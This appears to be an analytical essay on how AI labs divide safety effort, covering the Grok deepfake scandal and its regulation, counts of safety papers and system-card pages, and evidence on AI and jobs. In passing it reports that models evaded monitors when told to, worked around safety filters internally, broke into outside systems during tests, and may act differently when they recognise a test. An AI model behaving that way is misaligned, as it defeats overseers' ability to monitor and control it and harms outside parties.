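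X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January. The following week it said nobody could use Grok's account on X to put real people in revealing clothing, but the restriction did not cover Grok's own app and website. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the nonprofit's sample were still online on 15 January.

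Before release, a tester could have detected much of this simply by asking Grok to undress a consenting volunteer in a photograph. Testing the model alone would probably have missed the scale, though, which came from placing the image editor inside a social network, where strangers' photographs were available and the results were public.

xAI showed little sign of being preoccupied with explicit material. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot grew to an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. X did not mention Grok as a risk in any of its three annual risk reports to the European Union, and in one it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

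### Slow investigations and faster laws

Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations in January. Ofcom opened its case against X on 12 January and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. By mid-October it had not issued even a provisional finding. It had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content after X fixed a separate fault that let unverified accounts see pornography. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law* (2026) explains that the investigation excludes xAI because the law limits Ofcom's power over images that standalone chatbots create. The European Commission was still investigating X in December.

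In the United States, California opened an inquiry in January, and Virginia and Oregon filed the first state lawsuits on 23 November (Stanciuc, 2026, *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes*). SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, now owns both X and xAI. Both states say the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also says the companies broke trade law just by releasing Grok without good enough protections (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). If a court accepts Oregon's argument, a company could be liable for a weak safeguard even if it had never advertised a strong one. The courts have not yet decided either case. xAI has blamed at least one user, whom it sued in July for making sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized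 deepfakes*).

Legislators moved faster. Minnesota's ban on apps and websites that let users make such images took effect on 1 August, after xAI tried and failed to block the law, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Since 2 December, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies may sell a system capable of this in the EU only if it has "adequate technical safeguards", according to the European Parliament's announcement of the vote, *AI Act*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

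The EU has given developers a strong legal reason to test for this harm before release, since a company can hardly know whether its safeguards are adequate without testing them. The EU did this without setting a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Legislators could describe the forbidden output precisely and identify its victim, which they can't do for loneliness or lost jobs.

But frontier labs' tests protect people only from frontier labs' products. On the day the EU ban began, nine of the ten most visited "nudifier" websites, which claim to remove clothes from photographs, were still accessible in Germany and Italy. Mantzarlis reported that these sites had attracted 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Indicator tested ten sites. None rejected its picture because of the content, and six produced a nude image for free. At least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen,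 whose developer, Alibaba, lets anyone download it. The Commission has therefore also questioned Google, Apple and Meta about how people find such tools through app stores, search results and social media. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban and would rather see it vigorously enforce its existing rules.

### What remains of the charge

The complaint that labs fixate on explicit material is fair for adult erotica. OpenAI restricts erotica without good evidence that it harms adult readers, and investors' concern for the company's reputation helped keep the restriction in place. The complaint is also fair when a pornography filter blocks medical advice. But for child abuse material and non-consensual images, the failures at Meta and xAI came from overly permissive rules and inadequate safeguards.

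Explicit material doesn't dominate OpenAI's account of its priorities either. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it listed seven main safety points, mostly about cyberattack, resistance to jailbreaks, and the model's alignment and monitoring. None mentioned sexual content by name, and protections for users under 18 got one sentence. Reuel and colleagues found that developers report on sensitive content more consistently than on other social impacts, which is compatible with this because a refusal test takes little effort to run and report.

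The labs could answer the rest of the criticism by scoring these requests separately. Suppose a test contains 900 requests for adult erotica and 100 requests to undress real people, and the score is the percentage of requests refused. A model that refuses all the erotica but grants half the requests to undress someone would score 95%. A model that writes all the erotica but refuses to undress anyone would score 10%, although it would hurt far fewer people.

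## How much safety work goes to which harms

Separate scores would show how a model handles each kind of request, but not how much work its developer puts into each kind of harm. Since the labs' budgets are not public, researchers have counted research papers, developers' reports and benchmark questions instead. Their results conflict, partly because a paper, a report and a question represent very different amounts of work.

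### Research papers

The most quoted figure comes from Strauss and colleagues, who collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. To find the safety papers, they searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "alignment", then had an AI model check the results, which left 1,178 papers. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution with a fraction of it.

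They also searched the full collection for eight topics they considered risky once a product is in use, including medicine, finance, misinformation, factual accuracy and persuasion. The companies had 67 papers on these topics, or 4% of their output, and the universities had 217, or 6%. The companies had 8 papers on misinformation and the universities had 53.

The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI (1,527 after adjusting for authorship), including those unrelated to safety. A later summary for the AI Disclosures Project presents it as a share of safety work, and the other 96% as corporate "safety" outputs that address only concerns that arise before a product reaches the market. The data don't support that claim, which is much stronger.

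The paper's figures give a rough estimate that 12% of companies' safety papers cover the eight topics, a small share given that these topics include most of the harms on the critics' list. Strauss and colleagues counted 255 corporate safety papers after adjusting for authorship. The companies' 67 papers on the eight topics would be 26% of that total if all of them were about safety, but many were not. Across companies and universities together, only 38% of the misinformation papers and 18% of the finance papers qualified as safety research. Applying the combined rate for each topic to the companies' papers gives about 32 safety papers out of the 255. The companies' own rates may differ from the combined ones, but 12% is probably closer to the truth than 4%.

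The keyword search was crude. A paper counted under finance if its abstract merely contained the word "financial", but a study of propaganda counted under misinformation only if it also mentioned misinformation, disinformation, spam or phishing. Employment was not one of the eight topics, so the study can't show whether companies neglect job loss. The count also omits system cards.

These faults matter less when comparing companies with universities, because both were searched with the same keywords. If the companies had written about misinformation at the universities' rate, they would have published about 23 papers instead of 8. But they published 24 papers on hallucinations and coding errors to the universities' 28, which is twice the universities' rate. Customers notice when a product gets facts or code wrong, whereas most victims of a disinformation campaign are not the company's customers.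 This suggests that companies study present-day harms when those harms also make the product worse.

### What developers report about social impact

Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. For each of seven kinds of social impact, they scored the detail of the reporting from 0 to 3. A report scored 0 if it had no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators averaged 2.64.

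The method exaggerates this gap. The researchers found outside studies by searching for work on each kind of impact, and kept only peer-reviewed papers and public leaderboards. An outside paper on bias could therefore score well by covering bias alone, while a developer's report scored zero on every subject it omitted. The scores also measure only what labs disclose, and a lab can test something thoroughly without publishing anything about it.

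Sensitive content was the most consistently covered subject overall, but OpenAI averaged higher on bias (1.47) than on sensitive content (1.29), and Google scored 2.0 on both. Google had the most detailed reporting of 16 developers in a representative sample, with an overall average of 1.30, compared with 0.51 for Anthropic.

The working conditions of people who label training data and moderate content got the least attention. Of the developers' 186 reports, 15 (8.06%) mentioned them. In a paragraph on these workers in its September 2026 card, Anthropic says it works only with platforms committed to fair pay and safe practices. The paragraph gives no wages, hours or countries, so it would probably score 1.

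The average score for reporting on environmental impact fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the same quarter of 2025. Meta published detailed results on bias with its early Llama models but mentioned bias only vaguely with its most recent release. Other trends are harder to interpret because each quarter had few models and the developers varied. The overall average more than doubled between the second and third quarters of 2025, from 0.28 to 0.66.

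Reuel and colleagues studied only properties of the model and its development, and left out effects on society such as inequality and loss of trust. They also left out biosecurity, so neither their study nor the count of papers can be used to compare work on weapons with work on everything else.

### Questions in public benchmarks

One count of benchmark questions suggests the opposite of what the critics claim. For *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) had an AI model sort all 194,955 questions from six public question sets, five of which appear in the documents of major AI developers. The model sorted them by the capabilities and tendencies that the EU's Code of Practice tells developers to consider. On a sample of 597 questions, its labels agreed closely with those of human experts.

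| What the question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to state falsehoods | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Cyberattack | 31 |
| CBRN weapons | 17 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Judged by these question sets, developers would seem to focus on error and prejudice and neglect catastrophe. When Prandi and colleagues grouped the categories into the Code's four main risks, only 844 questions related to loss of control. Of those, 813 concerned misalignment with human values, and most of these tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

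The large numbers at the top of the table also overstate how much safety work goes to those harms. Most of the questions on falsehood come from MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, and any wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) alone supplied 96% of the questions on bias.

The count doesn't measure how a lab divides its effort, because the six sets leave out the labs' own weapons tests. Prandi and colleagues listed a SecureBio benchmark among those that OpenAI and Anthropic cite, but did not analyze it. They wanted to find out whether popular public benchmarks could show that a developer complies with EU law, and they concluded that the benchmarks could not.

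The share of safety work that appears to go to each harm depends heavily on the unit of measurement. BBQ, a bias test, has 58,492 questions, and a computer can ask and mark all of them without human help. Anthropic's September biology exercise, on crop protection, involved ten specialists. The bias test is far larger when measured in questions, but the biology exercise probably took far more of people's time.

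### Pages in the system cards

System cards cover both weapons and social harms, so they allow a comparison between the two that is missing from the other counts. The table shows the number of pages in each section of the safety chapters in the cards that Anthropic published in July 2026 for Claude Opus 5 and in September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Each count runs from one heading to the next, based on the page numbers in the contents lists. The table leaves out the introductions, the tests of general ability, the appendices and the chapters on the model's own welfare.

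| Subject | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment and automated AI research | 44 (41%) | 56 (45%) |
| Cyberattack | 16 (15%) | 14 (11%) |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 12 (11%) | 16 (13%) |
| Hijacking of AI agents by hidden instructions | 7 (7%) | 9 (7%) |
| Bias and political even-handedness | 5 (5%) | 5 (4%) |
| Factual errors and honesty | 5 (5%) | 5 (4%) |
| Forbidden requests in general | 4 (4%) | 5 (4%) |
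| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | 4 (4%) | 4 (3%) |
| Elections and influence campaigns | 3 (3%) | 4 (3%) |
| Child safety | 2 (2%) | 2 (2%) |
| Malicious coding and computer use | 2 (2%) | 2 (2%) |
| Risk-assessment procedure | 3 (3%) | 3 (2%) |
| Job loss, emotional dependence | no heading | no heading |
| Total | 107 | 125 |

By this measure, Anthropic does not spend most of its safety effort on weapons and sexual content. Chemical and biological weapons, forbidden requests and child safety together take up 18% of the September pages, or 30% if cyberattacks are included. Neither table of contents has a heading for adult sexual content. The largest subject by far is whether the model might deceive people, evade oversight or speed up the development of its successors.

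The page counts better support a broader version of the complaint, that labs give more attention to catastrophic risks than to present-day harms. Misalignment, automated research, cyberattack, and chemical and biological weapons, the subjects most closely tied to catastrophe, take up 69% of the September pages. Bias, factual errors, mental health, elections and influence campaigns take up 14%. In July the figures were 67% and 16%. Anthropic's September card has 27 pages on the model's own possible welfare and 18 on those five present-day subjects combined.

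Some of the sorting is debatable. Each card's alignment chapter has two pages on models that mislead users, which could count as a present-day harm, and agent hijacking certainly could. Counting both that way would raise the present-day share in September from 14% to 23%. Sections can also start halfway down a page, so the smallest page counts could be wrong by half or more.

Pages are also a poor measure of effort, because a judgement that a model is not secretly misaligned takes much longer to explain than a bias test that a computer runs in an afternoon. Counting only cards also leaves out relevant work that the labs publish elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers all of the company's models, has at least 66 pages on misalignment. Adding those to the September total would raise the share for misalignment and automated research from 45% to 64%, and cut the share for the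 five present-day subjects to 9%. In the other direction, the count misses Anthropic's research on societal impacts.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 in the same areas later in September, and the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has chapters on the same subjects in the same order. Outside readers may reinforce this emphasis. Mowshowitz's review of the November card has 37 headings, with 19 for the alignment chapter and one for the chapter that covers forbidden requests, child safety, mental health and bias. He was writing about what was new, so the difference partly reflects how little the second chapter changes between models.

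The number of words on each topic in OpenAI's safety summary for GPT-6 Astra gives some idea of the company's priorities. Of the roughly 830 words, about 53% concern alignment and monitoring of the model, 14% resistance to jailbreaks, 13% cyberattacks and 11% the model's conduct when browsing or working on a computer. The remaining 9% cover harmful requests and users under 18. The summary does not mention biological weapons, false information or employment.

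The detailed tests are more balanced than this suggests. OpenAI evaluates Astra's behaviour with under-18s in six categories: sexual content, emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, and gore. At least in this part of the card, sexual content has the same standing as emotional reliance, a harm critics say it displaced.

The two labs' cards therefore fit the popular complaint about weapons and sexual content much less well than they fit Strauss and colleagues' complaint that companies concentrate on the model and neglect what happens around it. This tally does not include Google DeepMind, whose testing may be distributed differently.

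### Why the effort falls where it does

Five explanations recur in the interviews and the critics' writing: reputation, ease of measurement, legal duty, concern about catastrophe, and politics. None of them explains the whole pattern.

Companies' concern for their reputation explains their attention to offensive output fairly well. One of the ten people Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that sensitive content is "heavily prioritized and gets very intensive evaluation", particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Hate speech from a chatbot can embarrass a company within hours because a single screenshot can show it, which isn't true of a slow change in the labour market. The same concern can also lead companies to disclose less. Another interviewee thought firms had stopped reporting environmental impacts because the subject had become "touchy" and they did not want to look bad.

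Much of what is in the alignment chapters counts against the theory that labs study only what flatters their products, even though warnings about a powerful model may also advertise its power. The longest item in OpenAI's summary is an admission that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to try. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had occasionally worked around safety filters during internal use, and raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

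Labs run many of their bias and accuracy tests because questions with known answers are easy to ask and mark. Some of the gaps exist because other harms are harder to measure. Reuel and colleagues concluded that developers report little on privacy and moderation labour partly because reliable methods are lacking, and one interviewee described designing new ones as "incredibly time consuming". But Anthropic gives misalignment more pages than any other subject, although it is among the hardest to test, not least because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Labs evidently accept poor measurements when they consider the risk serious enough.

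The law now requires some of this work. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's rules and the EU's Code of Practice. Under that framework, outside testers contribute to its decisions about systemic risks and releases. Three of the Code's four main risks, all but manipulation, match the largest subjects in the table. But the labs' first severe-harm frameworks predate those rules, so the law can't be the original reason for the emphasis.

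Legal duty is a more convincing explanation for the manipulation tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for manipulation, yet the September card refers to a "Tier 2 harmful manipulation threshold", which presumably belongs to the compliance framework. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safety training scored within the range for that threshold when it ran a simulated influence campaign. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and its targets were simulated. In the Opus 5 card, six weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged a version of Opus 5 without safety training to be well short of being able to run such a campaign alone.

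Strauss and colleagues partly blame what they call "x-risk" ideology. They trace research on alignment and dangerous capabilities to writers on existential risk such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argue that this tradition sees the danger as coming from the model itself, which draws attention away from the business that sells it. They support this with a history of ideas rather than a measurement. Still, the tally is what one would expect if they were right, because people who think a misaligned model could kill everyone will naturally write more about misalignment than about eating disorders.

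It is less clear now than when the critics wrote in 2025 that this counts as neglecting present-day harm. Models from several labs broke into outside companies' systems during tests in 2026, and Anthropic cited its disclosures of such incidents as the reason for raising its risk assessment. Some of the pages on misalignment therefore concern incidents that have already happened, though the harm so far has been tiny compared with the catastrophes the research is meant to prevent.

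Politics has most visibly affected work on bias. An interviewee from a commercial developer told Reuel and colleagues in September 2025 that bias was not a priority and that, "given the current political climate", the company played it down. Governments had moved in the same direction earlier that year. In February, Britain's AI Safety Institute, which tests models for the government, became the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards national security and risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

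These changes matter because the institutes do some of the testing that appears in the labs' cards. The British institute contributed two sections to the card for Opus 5, one in the chapter on cyberattack and the other in the chapter on alignment. A lab that wants a government's help in testing for bias or emotional dependence now has fewer places to ask. The labs' priorities predate the change of remit, but the change removed a possible source of pressure to broaden them. Anthropic still tests for bias and published results in both of the cards counted here.

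## Job loss and release testing

Anthropic's system cards have no heading for job loss, although Anthropic and OpenAI both study how AI affects work. Economists disagree about how many jobs AI has eliminated. Even if the number is large, a lab could not have discovered it by testing a model before release.

### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

An insurer's claims clerks do *exposed* work if a model could do many of their tasks, even if nobody uses it for them. The insurer *automates* a task, such as answering claims letters, when it has the model do it. *Labour displacement* happens when a clerk loses a job, or an applicant never gets one, because the insurer uses the model. The *net loss of employment* is the number of jobs displaced minus the number AI creates, at the insurer or anywhere else.

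Researchers need different data to measure exposure, automation, displacement and net job loss. They can estimate exposure from job descriptions alone, usually by rating how much a language model could help with the tasks listed for each occupation in O*NET, an American database. To measure automation, they need chatbot logs or surveys that show what people do with AI. For displacement, they need records of who joined and left each employer, ideally with information about which employers use AI. For net loss, they need figures for the whole economy and an estimate of what employment would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

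AI can displace many workers without causing a net loss of jobs. The labour economist Guy Berger is reasonably confident that AI won't cause persistent mass unemployment. But in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026), he also expects large changes in which jobs exist, with lower wages and costly moves for the workers affected. A clerk who ends up in a worse job has been harmed even if total employment is unchanged.

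### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at American firms that use the payroll company ADP. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

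Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% from 2022 in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 rather than 110 for every 100 in 2022). The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job loss across the economy.

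The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young people also left their jobs less often than before, and this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. The San Francisco Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a summary of Dallas Fed research, reports a similar pattern in a public household survey, with fewer young people moving straight from outside the workforce into highly exposed occupations. Some economists use "displacement" only for people who already had the job. By that definition, the payroll data show little displacement, because the people who lost out are mostly applicants.

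Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these figures as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the change. They checked several other explanations. The table shows how far young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, before and after adjusting for each explanation. The ranges are calculated from their published standard errors.

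| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25.0 to −10.8 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −25.8 to −9.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24.2 to −6.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19.5 to 1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19.2 to 3.2 |

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and higher rates discourage hiring, but adjusting for them barely changes the gap. In a February note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same economists explain that occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Construction, for example, is very sensitive but has little exposure to AI. Their sensitivity data do not distinguish between age groups, though, and young workers may differ.

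Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree makes much more difference. It halves the gap, and what remains could be due to chance. This is hard to interpret because jobs exposed to AI tend to be graduate jobs. Something unrelated to AI may have gone wrong for young graduates. Or AI may be replacing knowledge people acquire at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect the economists are trying to measure.

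Another possibility is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and have been correcting for it since. Exposed and less exposed occupations did diverge around that time. In an August summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and later fell below it. The gap also remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, where over-hiring is an especially common explanation.

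Government records show a similar decline. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau paper, compared industries within each state and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 24 fell by 12% in the most AI-exposed fifth over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's launch. Changes in monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline. However, hiring fell immediately after the launch, and few employers can have reorganised their work around a chatbot that quickly. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each firm's overall changes in employment, the decline became noticeable only in 2024, and they accept that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. AI is therefore a more plausible cause of the decline since 2024 than of the decline in 2023.

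Some graduates have found work, but in worse-paid jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) reports that among graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Orr and colleagues based each degree's exposure on the occupations its graduates entered before AI tools became widespread, so later career choices could not affect the measure.

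### Why other studies find little effect

Studies based on exposure can't show whether the employers that cut hiring were the ones using AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, checked this in Denmark. They surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, customer support specialists and office clerks, and 25,000 workers from 7,000 workplaces responded in late 2024. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared changes among workers who used chatbots with changes among similar workers who didn't. They made the same comparison between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't.

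The average effects of chatbots on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%. Young people's employment in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not cause the decline. But about 17% of chatbot users at workplaces with active AI initiatives had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output.

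This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the fall in hiring, though it has limits. The records end in December 2024, before the American gap widened from 15% to 19%. About 40% of workers had used chatbots at work even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so Humlum and Vestergaard were comparing workplaces with more and less AI use. A firm can also lose work to AI it doesn't use. If an advertising agency's clients start writing their own copy with a chatbot, the agency may stop hiring.

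The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, regularly updates an analysis of AI and American employment. On 14 October 2026 it reported no connection between its measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

That result doesn't rule out a serious problem for a small group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in 2022. A 19% shortfall among that 57% is only about 1% of all jobs in the sample, which would be easy to miss in figures for the whole workforce.

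*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked at a vulnerable group and found no clear effect. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not jump in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate showed no significant increase either. However, a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed, so the unemployment rate can't show the kind of loss that Orr and colleagues found in earnings. In November, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggested that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment.

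Researchers also disagree about pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had changed but base pay had not. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. They combined workers of all ages, which could hide a fall in employment among the young. They also found that wage growth fell most, by 24.3%, among service workers. This is surprising because people mostly use AI at desks, and it suggests that the estimate may partly reflect something else.

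### Call centres

Call centres are a narrower case, in which a chatbot can do much of the job's central task. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide headcount at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight.

Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, also compared call centres with other office work in the same middle-income countries. The two grew together before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, call centres stalled or shrank while the other work kept growing, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation. Only 10.8% of the call centre workers who changed jobs reached better-paid fields such as technical support or software. Half took other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

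Yet outsourcing in the Philippines, which employs about 1.9 million people, is still adding jobs, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict Revelio's figures, since Philippine outsourcing includes more than call centres, and the worldwide decline began in rich countries. AI may even be moving some jobs from countries like the United States to the Philippines. The economist Emma Harrington suggested in *Fortune* (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when AI removes language barriers.

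### What a release test would have to predict

To find out before release whether a model will cost jobs, a lab would have to predict how employers will use it. Suppose a call centre has 100 agents who each handle 100 calls a day, and a new model enables each of them to handle 125. The number of agents the centre needs is:

*agents* = *calls* / *calls per agent*

If the centre still receives 10,000 calls a day, it needs 10,000 / 125 = 80 agents, and 20 jobs disappear. If it lowers its prices and attracts more business, so that calls rise to 12,500, it needs all 100 agents. At 14,000 calls it needs 112. Before release, a lab could estimate the increase from 100 to 125 daily calls per agent by running a trial much like an uplift study. But testing the model would not show how many calls the centre will receive, and whether it loses 20 jobs or gains 12 depends on that number. The centre's managers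 might also cut everyone's hours, or keep all 100 agents and shorten waiting times.

Employers also choose among many models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main measure of exposure is based on what language models generally can do, so nobody could use it to attribute shares of the 19% gap to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A lab that compared employment before and after one of its releases would also be measuring the effects of its competitors' releases.

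Even if a lab could forecast job losses perfectly, it would have trouble turning the forecast into a test that a model can fail. The model's claims letters are equally good whether or not the insurer keeps its clerks, and a test that marked the model down for writing them would also penalise it for helping a clerk finish early.

Labs cannot practically detect job loss before it happens, but that does not excuse them from measuring the conditions that make it likely. A lab could test whether a new model can complete most of an occupation's tasks reliably and for less than a worker's wage, which would be an early sign that employers might soon try to replace people. This test would only be a substitute for measuring job loss, but labs accept substitutes in biology, where no tester observes a real attack.

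### What labs measure now

OpenAI's GDPval is the closest thing to such a warning. Testers give a model realistic assignments from dozens of occupations, and experienced professionals compare the results with human work without knowing which is which. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which AI systems matched or beat human professionals nearly half the time. Models have improved considerably since then.

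A high score on OpenAI's test shows that many tasks are exposed to AI, but not that employers will cut jobs. OpenAI specifies the assignments in advance, whereas employees often have to work out what the assignment is and then take responsibility for the result. OpenAI treats a higher score as progress, but the same score could be used both to advertise the model and to warn about unemployment.

Anthropic measures how its model Claude is used after release. For its Economic Index, it matches conversations to the tasks in O*NET and estimates how much use relates to each task. It also distinguishes conversations in which Claude does the task from those in which Claude helps a person do it. Index releases since September 2025 include use through Anthropic's programming interface, which businesses build into their own software.

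The index has been useful to outside economists. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it to separate occupations where people mostly had Claude do the task from those where people mostly used Claude for help. Young workers' employment had fallen in the first group, but they found no similar decline in the second. A standard increase in having Claude do the task was associated with a fall in employment of about 10 percentage points. This is their most direct evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates or a correction after the pandemic would not obviously produce this pattern.

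But the index covers only one company's customers, and Anthropic cannot tell from a conversation whether a clerk is getting help with a letter or a manager is doing the work of a clerk who has just left. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that their surveys covered users of every chatbot, as well as people who used none.

Anthropic's economists have also studied employment itself. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) proposed a measure called "observed exposure", which combines what models could do with what people use them for and gives more weight to automated uses. They found no significant rise in unemployment among exposed workers, and tentative signs that employers were hiring fewer young people. These findings broadly agree with the independent studies and are not especially flattering for an AI company to publish.

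None of this work is a safety evaluation, meaning a structured test for a defined harm. GDPval is a structured test, but it measures capability. The Economic Index tracks how models are used after release, and Massenkoff and McCrory studied the labour market, not a particular model. No lab appears to have delayed or changed a release because of any of these results. The nearest thing to an exception is Anthropic's threshold for a model that could replace the company's research staff, but the threshold is not meant to protect their jobs.

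### Who should deal with it

Labs can reply that job loss is a matter for governments, and they are partly right. Governments control the main remedies, such as unemployment benefits and retraining. They also have a better claim than labs to decide how much disruption a country should accept in return for cheaper services, since voters can remove them. Few people would want Anthropic or OpenAI to decide which occupations deserve protection.

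Critics answer that the labs choose what to automate and that only the labs hold the usage data. The claim about data is too strong, because researchers can also ask workers about their chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard did this, and *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026) describes a nationally representative survey that does the same in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also published *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* in August 2026. The strongest evidence on employment comes from payroll and government records, which the labs don't hold.

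Labs do have more detailed information about how people use their products, and they have it sooner. The Danish surveys were a year apart, while a lab can see a change in use within days. Researchers would learn most by linking labs' usage logs to employment records, to see whether companies that hand a task over to AI later hire fewer people to do it. This would require labs to share data, with safeguards for customers' privacy. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*, a review of 28 widely cited publications, argues that AI companies' data aren't enough on their own and should be combined with data from workers and employers. It also calls for independent checks of what AI tools can do.

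The critics' claim about choice is partly true. A lab decides which skills to train, which benchmarks to pursue and whether to sell a product as an assistant or as a replacement for staff. But customers also decide how to use the product. An employer can buy an assistant for 100 employees and then dismiss 20 of them. In the Economic Index, people use the same Claude models both to hand over tasks and to get help with them, so the lab's design doesn't determine which they do.

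Some labs' own predictions weaken the argument that job loss is not their responsibility. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. By 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman said he had expected more displacement than had occurred. If Amodei's forecast is even roughly right, the harm would be enormous, yet Anthropic's release rules do not depend on whether it is coming true.

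A labour ministry can study released models as well as anyone, but only the labs control access to unreleased ones. Before each release, a lab could list the occupations in which the new model can do substantially more of the work than the last one, and report how reliably it does that work and at what cost. Governments would still have to decide how to respond, but they would have some warning before employers could buy the model.

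## False information and political persuasion

Labs could test for false statements before release because, unlike job losses, they appear in a model's output. Critics usually list "misinformation" as a single neglected harm, but the word covers at least three. A chatbot might give a voter the wrong registration deadline. A propagandist might use a model to write 500 posts that deliberately give the wrong date. A ten-minute conversation with a chatbot might also change a voter's opinion on immigration, perhaps without the chatbot saying anything false.

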